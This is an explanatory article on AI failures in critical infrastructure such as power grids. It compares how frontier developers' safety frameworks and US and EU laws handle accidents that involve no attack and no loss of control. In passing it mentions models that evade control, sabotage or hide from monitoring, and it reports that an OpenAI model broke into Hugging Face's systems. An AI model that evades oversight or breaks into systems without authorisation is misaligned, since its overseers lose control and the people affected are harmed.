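# AI malfunction in critical infrastructure without an attacker or a loss of control

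## What an AI malfunction in critical infrastructure is

An AI malfunction in critical infrastructure is an accident in which an AI system that helps run an essential service fails and causes harm, without an attack or a loss of human control. Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety or the economy, such as power, water, transport, telecommunications and banking. Operators of these systems have long used statistical software. They later added machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by people, and more recently the general-purpose language models behind chatbots.

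Such systems fit into several parts of an electric utility's work. Control room operators must keep generation equal to demand from minute to minute. The day before, the utility forecasts demand, largely from the weather, and decides which power plants will run and at what output, a step the industry calls dispatch. Maintenance planners choose which transformer or turbine to take out of service before it breaks. In the field, small controllers hold voltages and pressures steady, and protective relays disconnect equipment when a reading goes out of bounds.

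AI is used, or has been proposed for use, in nearly all of this. Models forecast weather and demand, estimate which machines are about to fail, and recommend dispatch schedules or transport routes. Some adjust physical processes directly. AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out a series of actions without a person prompting each one, can write and install the software that the rest depends on.

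Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors and controls physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other security agencies, maps the uses of AI layer by layer. At the bottom, sensors supply the data on which developers train models. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold equipment in a known safe state. One level up, models scan control-system data for early signs of trouble and alert an operator. Across a whole site, models predict maintenance needs from stored records and recommend actions. Language models are mostly used above these layers, in the business offices, sometimes on data that the plant has exported.

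### Kinds of AI and kinds of use

A narrow model does the one task it was trained to do, such as predicting tomorrow's demand. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest current level of capability. A utility can use the same frontier model as a drafting assistant in one department and as an agent in another. Either kind of model can be used in an advisory role, where it recommends and a person acts, or in a closed loop, where its output goes straight to the equipment.

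Santee Cooper, South Carolina's public power and water utility, announced in September 2026 that it was adopting a model of each type. The narrow one is WeatherNext 2, a Google weather model that gives probabilistic forecasts up to 15 days ahead. The utility uses these to forecast demand, and Google is helping it build a custom version that accounts for two man-made lakes large enough to have their own microclimate. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the utility's chief financial officer, Tami Wilson, said that a one-degree variance in the forecast can change its power needs by about 100 megawatts, roughly the demand of tens of thousands of homes. If the utility runs short of power on a freezing or scorching day, emergency power can cost up to $100,000 an hour. Wilson also said that human operators would remain responsible for accountability and risk management, so the use is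 advisory.

The frontier model at Santee Cooper is Google's Gemini, which is used further from the physical grid. The utility is deploying several hundred licences across the organisation and using Gemini to run financial scenarios, including for a $10 billion grid expansion. Google Cloud (2026) said this was expected to cut the time those scenarios take by up to 75%, a projection that comes from the utility's own data. Wilson said that agents would carry out multi-step processes autonomously, but the utility did not immediately answer when Utility Dive asked which ones.

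NextEra, a large US power company, uses an AI tool called Optos Composer to plan dispatch and schedule outages across a whole system of plants at once. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reported savings of $20 million from dispatch optimisation. Google Cloud describes the tool as helping operating teams make market decisions quickly. People therefore still make the decisions, but they do so at speed, using a schedule too complex for them to recompute by hand.

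It is harder to name a site that uses AI in a closed loop. The small models inside modern controllers come closest, since a controller acts on equipment without waiting for a person. CISA also expects vendors to sell more "intelligent devices" with AI for engineering and modifying control, but it names no plant that runs this way, and neither Santee Cooper nor NextEra has described its tools as closed-loop. The US Department of Energy is funding work that moves in this direction. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes its funding of AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. Real-time support is still advice, but it gives the operator less time to question it.

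AI in critical infrastructure is usually a narrow model used in an advisory role. In early 2024 the federal agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector reported that predictive AI was the most common kind, and that their sectors had mainly applied AI to functions that were already partly automated. Later that year, *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji et al., 2024) reviewed government and academic accounts of AI in finance, energy and water and found no explicit example of generative AI, which produces text or code, in operational technology. It attributed this partly to fear of causing errors in critical equipment. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reported that demand forecasting and setting maintenance priorities were still the leading uses at US utilities. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could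 not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. This kind of gap holds back wider use.

These are impressions from surveys and trade reporting, and regulators also lack a count. On September 17, 2026, the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* quotes the commission's worry that AI systems are prone to "misconfiguration errors, cybersecurity attacks, and functional brittleness", among other faults. A brittle model works well in familiar conditions but tends to fail sharply in unfamiliar ones. The commission lists attacks and accidents together, as does much writing on AI and infrastructure.

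### The three-part split

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) separated them in 2024. It published safety and security guidelines for the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, which CISA had led in drafting, and sorted the risks by how the harm starts. Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure* sets out the three types:

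- attacks using AI, in which someone uses AI to plan or strengthen a physical or cyber attack on infrastructure;
- attacks targeting AI systems, in which someone manipulates or disables the AI on which the infrastructure relies;
- failures in AI design and implementation, in which a flaw in how people planned, built or ran an AI tool makes it malfunction and disturbs operations.

Only the category of failures in design and implementation concerns accidents. According to *Security Snippets*, a note on the guidelines by the law firm Hogan Lovells, DHS includes in this category brittleness, statistical bias, inconsistent maintenance, supply-chain vulnerabilities, and relying on AI too much or too little. This list is slightly broader than malfunctions. A supply-chain vulnerability may do no harm until an attacker finds it, and relying on AI too little means that an operator ignores a correct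 warning, which is a human error.

DHS based the three categories on assessments that the sector agencies had filed in January 2024. These covered more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which CISA grouped into ten types, such as forecasting, event detection and the automation of operations. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 17 of the assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and found that none had measured both how much harm an event would do and how likely it was. The agencies pointed out that they had been given only 90 days. The three categories are a sound way to separate accidents from attacks, but nobody had used them to establish which poses the greatest danger.

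It is unclear whether the guidelines still stand. DHS wrote them under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, according to GAO. Two months later, DHS closed its Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, one of several advisory bodies listed in its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025). The sector assessments have also stopped. DHS told GAO that it cannot develop new ones until a wider review of infrastructure policy ends. As of July 2026, DHS expected to meet GAO's request for better assessment guidance by March 31, 2027.

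DHS used the same three categories again in November 2024, in a framework that divides responsibilities among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and others. eWeek noted at the time that companies were free to ignore the framework, and CISA's *Partner AI Publications* lists it among DHS's key publications. The reading list in CISA's 2025 document on operational technology omits the 2024 guidelines. DHS appears to have neither withdrawn nor reaffirmed them. The guidelines were always voluntary, so operators' legal duties would not change if the guidelines lapsed. The three categories remain the clearest official statement that an AI accident differs from an AI attack.

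### Where the boundary runs

A malfunction here is a harmful failure of an AI system caused by error, brittleness, bad configuration or good-faith misuse, with no attacker and no AI system resisting or evading control. The last condition distinguishes malfunctions from loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The fault can lie with the developer, who makes the AI model, the operator, who runs the infrastructure in which it is used, or both.

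A wrong forecast meets the definition once it does harm. Every forecast has some error, and utilities hold reserve generation for that reason, so a one-degree error at Santee Cooper would usually only cost money. The serious case is a model that has performed well for years and then misses badly during a cold spell unlike anything in its training data, on the morning when reserves are lowest.

A misconfigured update counts as an AI malfunction if AI is part of the fault. For example, a utility might install a new version of its demand model with a wrong setting that supplies temperatures in Celsius, when the developer trained the model on Fahrenheit. The model's answers would be useless even though it computes exactly as its developer intended. An accident also counts if an AI agent causes it by making a bad change to ordinary control software. If an engineer installs a faulty update to conventional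 software and no AI is involved, the result is an ordinary software accident and doesn't count.

The category includes accidents in which a person made the decision but relied on bad advice from an AI system. For example, a maintenance model might rate a transformer as healthy, leading the planner to put off an inspection, and the transformer then fails. DHS counted this kind of overreliance as a failure of implementation. According to CISA, operators who rely on an AI system can miss safety information that the system has missed, and over time they lose the skill of running the equipment without it. If an intruder had tampered with the model's health ratings, the same transformer failure would fall outside the category because it would be the result of an attack.

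Large AI data centres draw so much electricity that a sudden change in their demand could disturb the grid around them. The trade press often covers this together with utilities' use of AI. Utility Dive introduces its collection on the subject by saying that AI affects the electricity industry "from both ends", as a source of demand and as a tool. Only AI used as a tool can malfunction in the sense meant here. A data centre can disturb the grid while all its models are working correctly, and a steel mill that used as much power would pose the same problem. The disturbance would fit the definition if an AI system managing the data centre's power use made an error that caused it.

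These cases can involve either narrow or general-purpose models, but the developer's duties often depend on which kind it is. A frontier risk list is the set of severe risks that a developer's safety framework, a code of practice or a law requires frontier developers to assess. The usual entries are weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and an accident with no attacker and no loss of control does not obviously fit any of them. Most of the AI now in control rooms is narrow and may never be covered by such a list. But as utilities hand more of their work to general-purpose models like Gemini, bad recommendations and faulty software changes will more often come from models whose developers have such a list to follow. If one of these errors blacks out a city, the operator will answer to its regulators. It is much less clear whether the developer should have had to assess the risk beforehand,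 and under which category.

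## Where frontier risk lists put such accidents

Whether a developer has to assess the risk of an infrastructure accident depends on the wording of a few documents. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the severe risks they check for as their models improve. Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

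A hypothetical accident makes the lists easier to compare. A frontier model advises the dispatchers of a regional grid. During an ice storm, sensors along several transmission lines ice over, and their readings stick at the last value before the freeze. The model treats the steady readings as a sign that the lines have spare capacity and recommends sending more power through them. The dispatchers, busy with dozens of other alarms, accept the advice. The lines fail, others overload, and a city loses power for four days in freezing weather. Sixty people die, and property damage comes to $2 billion. Nobody attacked the grid or misused the model, and the dispatchers could have overruled it or switched it off at any time.

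### Whether the harm is large enough

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The definition sets a threshold of harm and lists ways a model might cause it. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The ice storm exceeds both figures. It also meets the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in 2026 to follow California's definition closely.

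OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU Code, uses nearly the same figures. It defines systemic risk as foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will "materially contribute to greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses. On its own, this definition covers the ice storm.

Developers' voluntary frameworks set a much higher threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The ice storm would have to be at least thirty times deadlier, or a hundred times costlier, to count. Few blackouts have come close. When much of the Texas grid failed in February 2021, the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put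 the economic loss at $80 billion to $130 billion. OpenAI says in a footnote that it chose a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and gives no figures. A four-day power outage in one city is neither an existential threat nor a fundamental destabilization of global systems. In the same footnote, Anthropic explains that it handles laws with specific thresholds, such as SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

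OpenAI and Anthropic each keep two lists, one of the dangers they consider worst and one written for regulators. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and says its governance framework applies the relevant parts of the Preparedness Framework to new legal requirements. Many more possible accidents, including this one, meet the lower legal threshold. But the companies took the types of risk on their legal lists largely from the older frameworks.

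### Whether any listed route fits

Under SB 53, a large enough harm counts only if the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without supervision, or evades the control of its developer or user. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants a stricter law, similarly summarises these three routes as CBRN attacks, autonomous criminal activity such as cyberattacks, and loss of control.

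The ice storm involves no weapon, so only unsupervised conduct and evasion could cover it. The first requires that the model's conduct have "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but dispatchers read the recommendation and acted on it. A lawyer could argue, with some force, that their approval was not meaningful because they had no time to check the advice. Even if that argument succeeded, the conduct would also have to be a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it.

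That requirement would exclude the accident even if the utility had used the model in a closed loop with nobody watching and many people had died. All the listed crimes require a guilty state of mind, so harm from an error without intent is left out. Murder in California requires malice, which can include acting with conscious disregard for human life, but a dispatcher who honestly misread a frozen sensor would not have acted with malice. Involuntary manslaughter, which can rest on criminal negligence, is the crime closest to a fatal blunder, but SB 53 does not list it.

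The accident doesn't count as evasion either, because evading control ordinarily means escaping or getting around it, and the dispatchers could always ignore the model or turn it off. Some writers use "loss of control" more loosely, but SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk uses the narrower verb "evade."

Earlier bills came closer to covering accidents. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered conduct without meaningful human intervention, but it included crimes that require only recklessness or gross negligence. A closed-loop version of the ice storm could have qualified if the model's error was bad enough. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had similar wording and a clause for other grave harms of comparable severity. The current laws contain neither provision, and New York's amendments replaced the negligence wording with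 the shorter list of crimes in California's current law.

The same gap affects what a developer must report afterwards. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", which include harm from a catastrophic risk, certain thefts of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), some kinds of deception by a model, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The ice storm could qualify only as a loss of control, which the law does not define. On the narrow reading, Californian law would not require the developer to report an accident that killed 60 people.

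The developers' own lists also leave out such accidents. OpenAI's governance framework "currently addresses" four categories: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control covers "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", including evading controls and autonomous conduct that would be one of the crimes in SB 53. The framework's tiers for this category grade a model's autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential for unauthorised action. The ice-storm model fits these tiers poorly because it took no action and its users had authorised its advice, though someone could argue that a person cannot "reliably direct" a model that misreads its inputs.

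The word "accidents" appears once in OpenAI's categories, under CBRN, which covers "attacks or accidents" involving the design, release or use of related weapons or materials. An AI error that led to a release of radioactive material might qualify, but one that cut off a city's electricity would not, even if it killed more people.

Anthropic comes closest to describing the setting. One threshold in its policy concerns misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose aims differ from those their developers intended, in high-stakes settings. It applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. The policy adds that the risk, which is now mostly a concern inside AI companies, may later extend to AI used "within government and other high-stakes settings", which could include a grid control room. However, the system must also have some capacity for subterfuge,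 and the threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The policy uses the word "inadvertently" to describe how a system might come to be directed towards sabotage, not to extend the threshold to accidental errors.

Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 covers cyber offence, CBRN threats, AI sabotage and loss of control. It too has no category for ordinary error.

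Google DeepMind's framework has a similar structure. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) lists its thresholds as CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and misalignment. When announcing the framework's September 2025 revision, Google DeepMind (2025) described the misalignment risk as misaligned models that "might interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down their operations". Here, the operators are the people running the AI, and an iced-over sensor does not stop them from shutting it down.

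| List | Is the harm large enough? | Closest listed risk | Decisive words | Does the accident fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No | Long-range autonomy, a risk still under research | "without being directed by a human" | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Loss of control | "inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | No | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | "carry out sabotage" | No |
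| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Yes, by SB 53's figures | Sabotage or loss of control | "AI sabotage and loss of control" | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 revision | Unclear | Misalignment | "interfere with operators' ability to direct, modify or shut down" | No |
| EU Code, specified risks | No fixed figure | Loss of control | "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down" | No |
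| EU Code, duty to identify other risks | No fixed figure | Risks to safety or public security | An open list | Possibly |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Unsupervised crimes | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Yes | Unsupervised crimes | Follows SB 53 | No |

### Europe's longer and shorter lists

The EU's rules are the only ones in the table that might cover the accident, because they use a much broader idea of risk. Recital 110 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles, lists systemic risks that general-purpose models could pose, starting with "major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors" and serious consequences for public health and safety. The ice storm accident involves all three. The recital also includes model reliability among the conditions that influence such risks, so the risks it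 describes do not require an attacker or a loss of control.

A recital helps courts and regulators interpret a law but creates no duty by itself. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks comes from Article 55, which applies to the developers of the most capable models. The Code of Practice turns this duty into a procedure and specifies four risks that every signatory must always assess: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's four categories follow this list almost word for word. Major accidents are not among the four, and critical infrastructure appears as a possible target of cyberattacks.

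But the Code also requires signatories to look for other systemic risks. They must list risks that could stem from the model, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They then analyse each candidate and decide whether it is systemic. The Code's examples of candidate risks include major accidents and risks to critical sectors or infrastructure. It lists a lack of reliability as a possible source of risk, alongside more familiar dangerous capabilities. A developer that followed this procedure conscientiously would at least have to consider a case like the ice storm.

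A developer could still decide that the risk doesn't meet the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, the series of companies that build on or use a model. The developer could argue that misreading a frozen sensor is not specific to advanced models, since weaker models and simple programs do it too. A counterargument is that a utility would put a general-purpose model in its control room only because the model was so capable, so the accident results from that capability even though the error is ordinary. Whether the risk meets the requirement about spread depends on how many utilities use the same model, because an accident on one grid looks local unless the same flaw affects many others.

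The results published so far suggest that the open-ended duty has had little effect on the lists. OpenAI's governance framework, which serves as the public summary of its framework under the Code, lists only the four specified categories. However, OpenAI also describes a wider process for identifying risks that draws on outside experts, industry bodies and governments. Developers also give the EU's AI Office fuller documents than they give the public, so one of them may have considered and rejected infrastructure accidents in an unpublished document.

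European rules are clearer about what happens after an accident. A signatory to the Code must report a serious incident to the AI Office if its model was involved, directly or indirectly. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The Code allows two days for an initial report of such a disruption and ten days for one of a death. It could be disputed whether a blackout that ends after four days is irreversible, but the 60 deaths would make the accident a serious incident anyway. The developer would therefore have to report the accident if it learned that its model was involved, even though it might never have had to assess the risk beforehand. Separate duties for high-risk uses of AI fall mainly on those who build and run the particular system.

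### Why the lists leave accidents out

Most of these lists start with a capability and then identify the harm it makes possible. OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model could do, alone or by helping a person, that would make severe harm meaningfully more likely. In either case the model succeeds at a difficult task, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a hardened network. The ice-storm model failed at a task that its developer and users wanted it to do, so a search for dangerous capabilities would not reveal that risk.

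OpenAI grades models for loss of control in three tiers, but a model in a lower tier can pose a greater risk of accidents. A model in the lowest tier can reliably complete complex tasks but falls short of expert humans. One in the highest outperforms the world's leading experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods and can hide from monitoring. These tiers measure autonomy and skill but leave out how much a utility depends on the model's answers. A dispatcher relying on a model for advice is at greater risk with a mediocre Tier 1 model than with a trustworthy expert-level one. However, greater capability also raises the risk of accidents, because people give better models more important work and check them less.

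This approach treats infrastructure either as the target of an attack or as something an autonomous system might take over or sabotage. On attacks, OpenAI's cyber category in the governance framework includes those "on critical systems", and the Preparedness Framework warns of people "hacking military or industrial systems". On autonomous systems, Recital 110 reports that international discussions had drawn attention to models' capacity to "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure", language that also appears in the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers. Neither case covers the utility's model, which is a useful but fallible part of the grid.

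The legislative history of California's SB 53 shows the same reasoning. An earlier version of the bill defined "dangerous capabilities" separately. Legislators later merged that term into the definition of catastrophic risk, where three routes to harm now serve the purpose of the earlier list of capabilities.

The lists also share origins. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve developers with one. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing risks. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the companies' frameworks then served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Eight of the nine rows in the table end in "No", but much of that agreement comes from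 copying rather than from independent judgements that accidents belong elsewhere. A category missing from the early frameworks was likely to stay missing from later ones.

OpenAI has published more than most developers about how it chooses which capabilities to track. A capability becomes a "Tracked Category", which OpenAI measures at each covered release, if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI wrote these five criteria for capabilities, so applying them to an accident takes some adjustment.

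A risk is *plausible* if someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm that frontier AI enables. In the ice storm case, frozen readings lead to bad advice, which leads to an overloaded line and a blackout. That blackout is too small to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the same pathway could lead to a larger one across several states. The grid's other safeguards might stop it first, but the risk probably still meets the criterion, which requires a pathway and not a probability.

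*Measurable* means that OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for harm. The accident meets this criterion only in part. Testers could feed a model simulated data from a frozen grid and count its mistakes. The result would be informative, but it would depend heavily on the utility's sensors, how the utility had connected the model and what its dispatchers did with the advice. A model could do well in the simulation and still fail in a control room that OpenAI had never seen.

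The risk does not meet the *severe* criterion if judged by this accident, with its 60 deaths and $2 billion in damage. But OpenAI's wording requires only a plausible threat model somewhere within the capability area. Someone arguing for a new category would therefore point to a multi-state blackout in midwinter, and would need good evidence that an AI error could cause one well beyond the scale of the 2021 Texas blackout.

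*Net new* is the hardest criterion to meet. It requires an outcome that nobody could bring about at the same scale, by the same "threat actor" or for the same cost using tools available in, say, 2021 without frontier AI. Grids failed long before anyone used a language model. In August 2003, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room and helped a local problem grow into a blackout affecting about 50 million people. A bigger AI accident would not help to meet the criterion, because the harm would still be a blackout. OpenAI's wording is part of the reason accidents have difficulty qualifying. A weapon that experts could already make counts as net new if a novice can now make it, since the threat actor has changed. An accident has no threat actor, and nobody is trying to keep its cost down. An accident would be most likely to qualify through scale, if the same model gave the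 same bad advice to many grids at once.

The accident easily meets the last criterion, *instantaneous or irremediable*, because people feel the harm within hours and deaths from cold are irreversible.

OpenAI's omission of such accidents is consistent with its own criteria. The deciding criterion is that a risk must be "net new", which suits a framework about powers that people did not have before but is a poor test for accidents, because the usual worry is that a new technology will cause a familiar disaster more often.

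In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, so the criteria may change. OpenAI is revising the framework because one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, appeared close to the highest threshold for cyber capability. Neither reason concerns accidents of this kind. The announced changes cover monitoring, alignment and security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that most of the existing framework dates from December 2023.

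Such accidents are probably left out partly because they are hard to measure. That cannot be the whole explanation, since OpenAI lists harmful manipulation while calling its approach to that risk exploratory. Developers may also prefer a short list. The obligations that Anthropic (2026) proposed to legislators in June, for example, cover four risks, which The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists as biological weapons, large-scale cyber capabilities, loss of control and automated AI research.

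A company can still address a risk that it has removed from its framework. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It could handle infrastructure accidents in a similar way, through terms of use or advice to utilities. OpenAI also has a broad incident response plan. Staff, customers or the press can alert the company to an incident, and a response team then looks for the root cause, so that team might well investigate the ice storm accident.

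Infrastructure accidents have no category of their own, so they miss the assessment that listed risks get. For CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, OpenAI estimates how severe and how likely the harm is before it deploys a model. It tests the model against set tiers and does not deploy it if the remaining risk is too high. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that judgement. If infrastructure had been a category, that record might have included a warning that nobody had tested the model on faulty sensor data, which the utility could have read before the winter.

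### Lists that name accidents

Risk lists organised by how harm arises tend to include accidents. The best known is in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Its 2026 edition sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two categories resemble the DHS split between attacks and failures. Malfunctions include separate entries for reliability problems and loss of control, and the ice storm case belongs under reliability. According to the report, errors by AI agents are harder to catch because an agent may act before anyone can step in.

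Of the same two entries, loss of control appears in the EU Code and OpenAI's governance framework, and California covers much of it through evasion. Reliability appears in none of the three. The report informs governments but obliges nobody to test anything, so its reliability class could include everything from a wrong answer in a chat to a blackout. A regulator who adopted that class would have to decide which errors were serious enough to count.

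A report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, includes a risk class called "Critical System Risks". This class is named after the kind of system at risk, whereas most Western lists name their classes after a weapon, a capability or a behaviour of the model.

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy that works on AI safety, published the clearest example of a frontier risk list that includes such accidents. Their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* follows the tradition of OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists and sets "red lines" that a model must not cross. It divides risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks. The accident category covers operational failures, model misjudgements and improper human operation where AI is part of safety-critical infrastructure,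 including failures that set off others. The ice storm fits this description almost exactly.

The laboratory's framework defined this class of accident, but its testing did not cover it. A technical report that the laboratory published alongside the framework assessed a range of frontier models in seven areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between models. All seven concern misuse or loss of control, so a model could have passed the whole assessment without being tested on a fault such as a frozen sensor.

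## The case for leaving accidents to operators and regulators

One defence of the short lists is that an accident like the ice storm is a matter for the utility and its regulator, whatever software was involved. Much of this view comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expect it to transform society over decades, and think people can keep control of it with institutions and engineering methods that mostly exist already. They later explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that by "normal" they did not mean mundane or predictable.

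### Accidents as an ordinary engineering problem

The essay gives the primary responsibility for preventing accidents to "deployers and developers". Deployers are the organisations that use an AI system, which in infrastructure means the operators. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to give both groups enough reason to be careful in many cases, and they want safety regulation to fill the gaps.

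Their preference for operators comes from a later passage about who should have control. They describe five levels (governments, model developers, application developers, deployers and end users) and favour an approach in which people usually exercise control at the lowest level possible. They also think regulators are right to concentrate on how people use AI instead of how companies develop it, with exceptions such as transparency rules. And they doubt that anyone can reliably identify AI's risks before deployment, when a developer consults its risk list.

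Much of their optimism rests on methods that engineers used long before AI. A fail-safe puts equipment into a known safe state when something malfunctions. A circuit breaker, in the broad sense they use, stops an operation when a reading crosses a set threshold. Redundancy means duplicating critical components. The principle of least privilege, from cybersecurity, gives each person or program only the access that its task requires. The essay also notes that for jobs too fast for people, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers built narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and left people in charge of the whole.

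In the ice storm, a utility using these methods could have rejected readings from any sensor that had stayed at the same value for implausibly long. It could then have used cautious winter limits for that line, which the model was not permitted to change. Engineers could write and test both rules without knowing how the model worked. That is a good reason to expect the old methods to work for AI too, at least for errors that someone has anticipated.

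Narayanan and Kapoor have much less confidence in having a person approve every recommendation, which was the only check in the ice storm. They expect such approval either to become a rubber stamp or to be replaced by a cheaper and less safe arrangement. They prefer audits before and during use, and monitoring that brings in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly.

Their evidence that companies will take this trouble comes mainly from self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the industry on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe poor safety contributed to both failures. But these are only a few companies, and a crash is easy to trace to the car that caused it. The essay itself contrasts transport with social media, where researchers still disagree about what caused which harms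 and regulators have been slow to act.

Investigators study large blackouts closely, but according to the expert quoted by Wilden, most US utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done. Most households also can't switch to another grid after a blackout. In the electricity sector, regulators would have to apply most of the pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect from the market.

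Kapoor and Narayanan have since put more weight on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In May 2026, they argued in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, against "extraordinary" government action on AI. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. They were writing mainly about misuse, but they listed power grids among the systems that are under-defended today. They also called the US government's record on resilience underwhelming, which makes it harder to argue for leaving accidents to public authorities.

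By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were writing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that resilience "must become central" and that institutions, though a source of stability, need "serious reforms". Narayanan (2026) also said in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the whole framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI that improves itself.

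By Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, adding an accident category to a developer's list would be a mild intervention. A legislature could create the category through ordinary lawmaking, and it could require an assessment without banning anything. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay even recommends mandatory reporting of adverse events, whichever view of AI proves right. They therefore give strong reasons for operators to do most of the work of preventing accidents, but weaker reasons for leaving accidents off the list. There are also five more specific arguments for leaving them off.

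### The operator sees the plant

The argument from operator control has three premises:

1. Whether a model's wrong answer does harm depends on the equipment and people around it.
2. The operator can inspect and change that setting, while the developer of a general-purpose model usually can't.
3. Whoever can find and remove a hazard should be responsible for it.
4. Therefore, operators should be responsible for preventing AI accidents.

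Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay "AI safety is not a model property", which *At a glance*, an index of their work, lists among its foundations, is about misuse. A marketer and a fraudster can make the same request for a persuasive email, and the model can't distinguish them. This point about missing context applies at least as well to accidents. A utility knows which of its sensors tend to ice over and how much spare capacity it has on a given morning, while the model's developer may not even know that the utility is using the model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends a similar division of labour, in which deployers assess and reduce the "risks of AI use cases, not systemic risks".

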